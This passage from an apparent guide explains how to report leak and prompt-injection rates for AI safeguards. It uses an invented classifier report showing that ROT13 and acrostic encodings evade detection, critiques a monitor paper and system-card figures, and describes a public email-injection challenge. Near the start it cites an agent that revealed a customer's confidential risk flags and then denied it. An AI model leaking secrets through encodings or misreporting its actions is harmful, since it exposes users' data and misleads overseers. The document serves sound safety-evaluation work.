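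The judge in that study read both the agent's replies and the text it entered into its tools. It could not rely on the agent's own account. In one refund case, an agent showed a customer the confidential risk flags on his record, then stated that it had not revealed them.

### A worked report

Suppose a company advertises "99% of leaks blocked" for a classifier that protects the six-character code. A reader might conclude that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting the code. Here is the full report on the same test, with invented figures.

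| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret | A random six-character code, different in each conversation |
| Leak | The whole code, in any form that a reader who knows the encoding can recover; partial leaks not counted |
| System | Classifier 2.1 at threshold 0.5, with version 4 of the assistant, 1 to 12 June |
| Testers | Company staff for the output test; an outside firm, paid by the company, for the attackers |
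| Attackers | 50 people who knew about the classifier, saw every reply and could send up to 100 messages each |
| Exclusions | None |

The output test used 2,000 outputs that leaked the code.

| Form of the code | Used in training | Outputs | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |
| Base64 | Yes | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 1.1% |
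| Hexadecimal | Yes | 460 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 1.2% |
| ROT13 | No | 20 | 6 | 30% | 14.5% to 51.9% |
| Acrostic | No | 20 | 12 | 60% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| All | | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% |

The next table counts the people who had submitted the correct code after a given number of messages.

| Messages allowed | Attackers with the code | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
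| 10 | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| 100 | 19 of 50 | 38% | 25.9% to 51.8% |

The classifier also blocked 30 of 10,000 ordinary replies (0.3%) and 44 of 200 replies to innocent requests to encode text (22%).

The advertised 99% is correct, but it depends on the mix of outputs. Half of the 2,000 outputs were plain text that a simple matcher would catch, and 1,960 were in forms the classifier had trained on. The classifier missed 18 of the other 40, which used unfamiliar encodings. If each of the five forms had equal weight, the average miss rate would be 18.1%. The sample of acrostics is small, but even the lower end of the interval for their miss rate is far above 1%.

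An operator who has read the full report might still use the classifier to catch accidental leaks. It would be a poor choice for protecting something valuable from a persistent attacker, since 19 of 50 people got the code. Limiting each person to ten messages would help only if attackers couldn't open new accounts. A help desk for programmers would also have to accept that the classifier blocks about a fifth of replies to encoding requests.

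### A leak rate of 0.0%

The monitor that Tapwal and colleagues tested on four cooperating agents had a leak rate of 0.0% in 2,000 tasks. Their paper covers much of the list. It names the models, specifies that the attacker can only write the request, and gives leak rates for 13 attack categories. The researchers trained the monitor on secrets from a medical system and tested it on secrets from a payment system, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the training secrets.

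The breakdown by category helps in judging the competing defences. The strongest, a trained model called Span Tagger, had an overall leak rate of 15.0%, but its rate was 0% in one category and 23.3% for encoded leaks.

The grading is weaker because the grader looked only for secrets in plain text, even in the 151 encoded-leak tasks. The 0.0% leak rate on those tasks therefore doesn't show that the monitor stopped encoded leaks.

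A separate test encoded secrets in eight ways, including hexadecimal and ROT13, and the monitor detected at least 95.9% of them in each case. Its average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751 across all eight. Scores this steady may mean that software encoded the text after the model had written it. If so, because the monitor relies on the model's word probabilities, the test doesn't show how it responds when the model does the encoding itself.

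The paper's figures on false alarms conflict. It reports no false alarms, but on a subset of 200 tasks, 13.6% of the monitor's alarms were false. It also reports that 30.8% of harmless tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, although the monitor is supposed to halt an output at 0.60. The monitor reportedly left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, but 71.2% of tasks leaked without it, so stopping every leak should have meant changing about 71% of outputs, not 10.7%.

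Tapwal and colleagues built both the monitor and its test, which did not include adaptive attackers. Their result supports the statement that no secret appeared in plain text in the final output of 2,000 artificial tasks.

### System cards with several attempt budgets

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Several recent cards from Anthropic report how often prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material an agent reads, succeeds within different numbers of attempts. The table's rates for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

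| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test of indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test of indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Readers could not have calculated the right-hand column from the left. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would rise to 99% over 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. That is still more than 13 times the rate for a single attempt.

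The card for Opus 4.6 also separates results by where the agent works and whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts, so an average over both settings would not have described either one accurately.

Other developers have reported less. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on the model's connections to other services. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

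None of these percentages is a leak rate for the six-character code. Prompt injection can make an agent do many things besides revealing a secret, and a user can extract a secret without it. Operators can use the cards to compare models, but they still need to test for leaks with their own classifier in place.

### A public challenge with no leaks

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. Irarrázaval names the model, Opus 4.6, and prints the security instructions he gave it.

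Irarrázaval also lists problems with the test. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers generally had no replies to learn from. After about 500 emails, the assistant recorded in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. It also processed the early emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval changed the setup partway through because of this.

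The upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.05% if the 6,000 emails had been independent tries under constant conditions, but they were not. The average person sent only about three. The result is good evidence about strangers who send a few emails and get no answer, but little evidence about someone who can hold a long conversation with the assistant.

### What government evaluations add

The study by Baek and colleagues is an example of official practice, not a rule for others. Two government institutes, one in Singapore and one in Korea, ran the same tasks on the same three models, using test software they had built separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's tests and in 21 of 60 in Korea's. Test software can therefore greatly affect results, so a report should identify it.

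The study prints counts beside its percentages, which lets readers find mistakes. One table gives a safety score of 80.0% next to the count 242 of 284, which is 85.2%. The institutes also had people review a 10% sample of the runs to check whether the model judge had applied the criteria correctly.

A leak report should also state whether its intervals apply only to the requests tested or to similar requests as well. Keller and colleagues draw this distinction in their report for NIST.

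### Wording that a rate supports

A claim based on a test should state the conditions of that test. The first three rows of the table use invented results, two of them from the worked report. The last row concerns a restriction like those in the previous section.

| Basis | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 1,000 independent tries | "For tries like these, the leak rate is probably below 0.3%." | "Nobody can extract the code." |
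| 1,980 of 2,000 leaking outputs blocked | "It blocked 99% of our test leaks, but only 55% of those in new encodings." | "It stops 99% of attackers." |
| 19 of 50 attackers got the code | "38% of our testers got the code within 100 messages." | "It is 62% secure." |
| An allow-list that covers every route out | "The agent can't send data to unlisted addresses." | "The agent can't leak data." |

Headlines often omit the test conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's test. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate for similar ones could be as high as 2.3%, and an attacker can look for a different kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* is more careful, describing an adaptive attacker's 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved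 problem.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how quickly a measured rate of zero can become outdated. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in its programming agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. An independent researcher, Johann Rehberger, then tried a new attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are consistent because the first covered only the attacks in those scenarios.

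The age of a test matters for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated common robustness tests, meaning they score too close to perfect for the tests to reveal much. A report should say when its attacks were written and whether the developer could have trained on them.

### Publishing rates without publishing attacks

A full report gives attackers some help, which developers may object to. The worked report, for example, reveals that acrostics get past the classifier far more often than base64 does. But attackers who can chat with the system can find that out for themselves, as contestants did in 2024 with their practice chats. A buyer who sees only "99% blocked" is less likely to learn about this weakness before the code leaks.

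Publishing a leak rate also reveals much less than publishing working attacks. A report can state that the classifier missed 12 of 20 acrostics without printing the requests that made the model write them. An attack's success often depends on its exact wording, as Rahman and Kim found when they reworded their planted pages.

If a weakness is serious and the developer can't fix it quickly, the report can temporarily leave out the name of the attack family and still give its miss rate as the worst result. The developer can also share the prompts and graded outputs, under a confidentiality agreement, with an outside tester who can check the grading. Keeping the prompts private also prevents other developers from training their classifiers on them, so the test remains useful for the next version.
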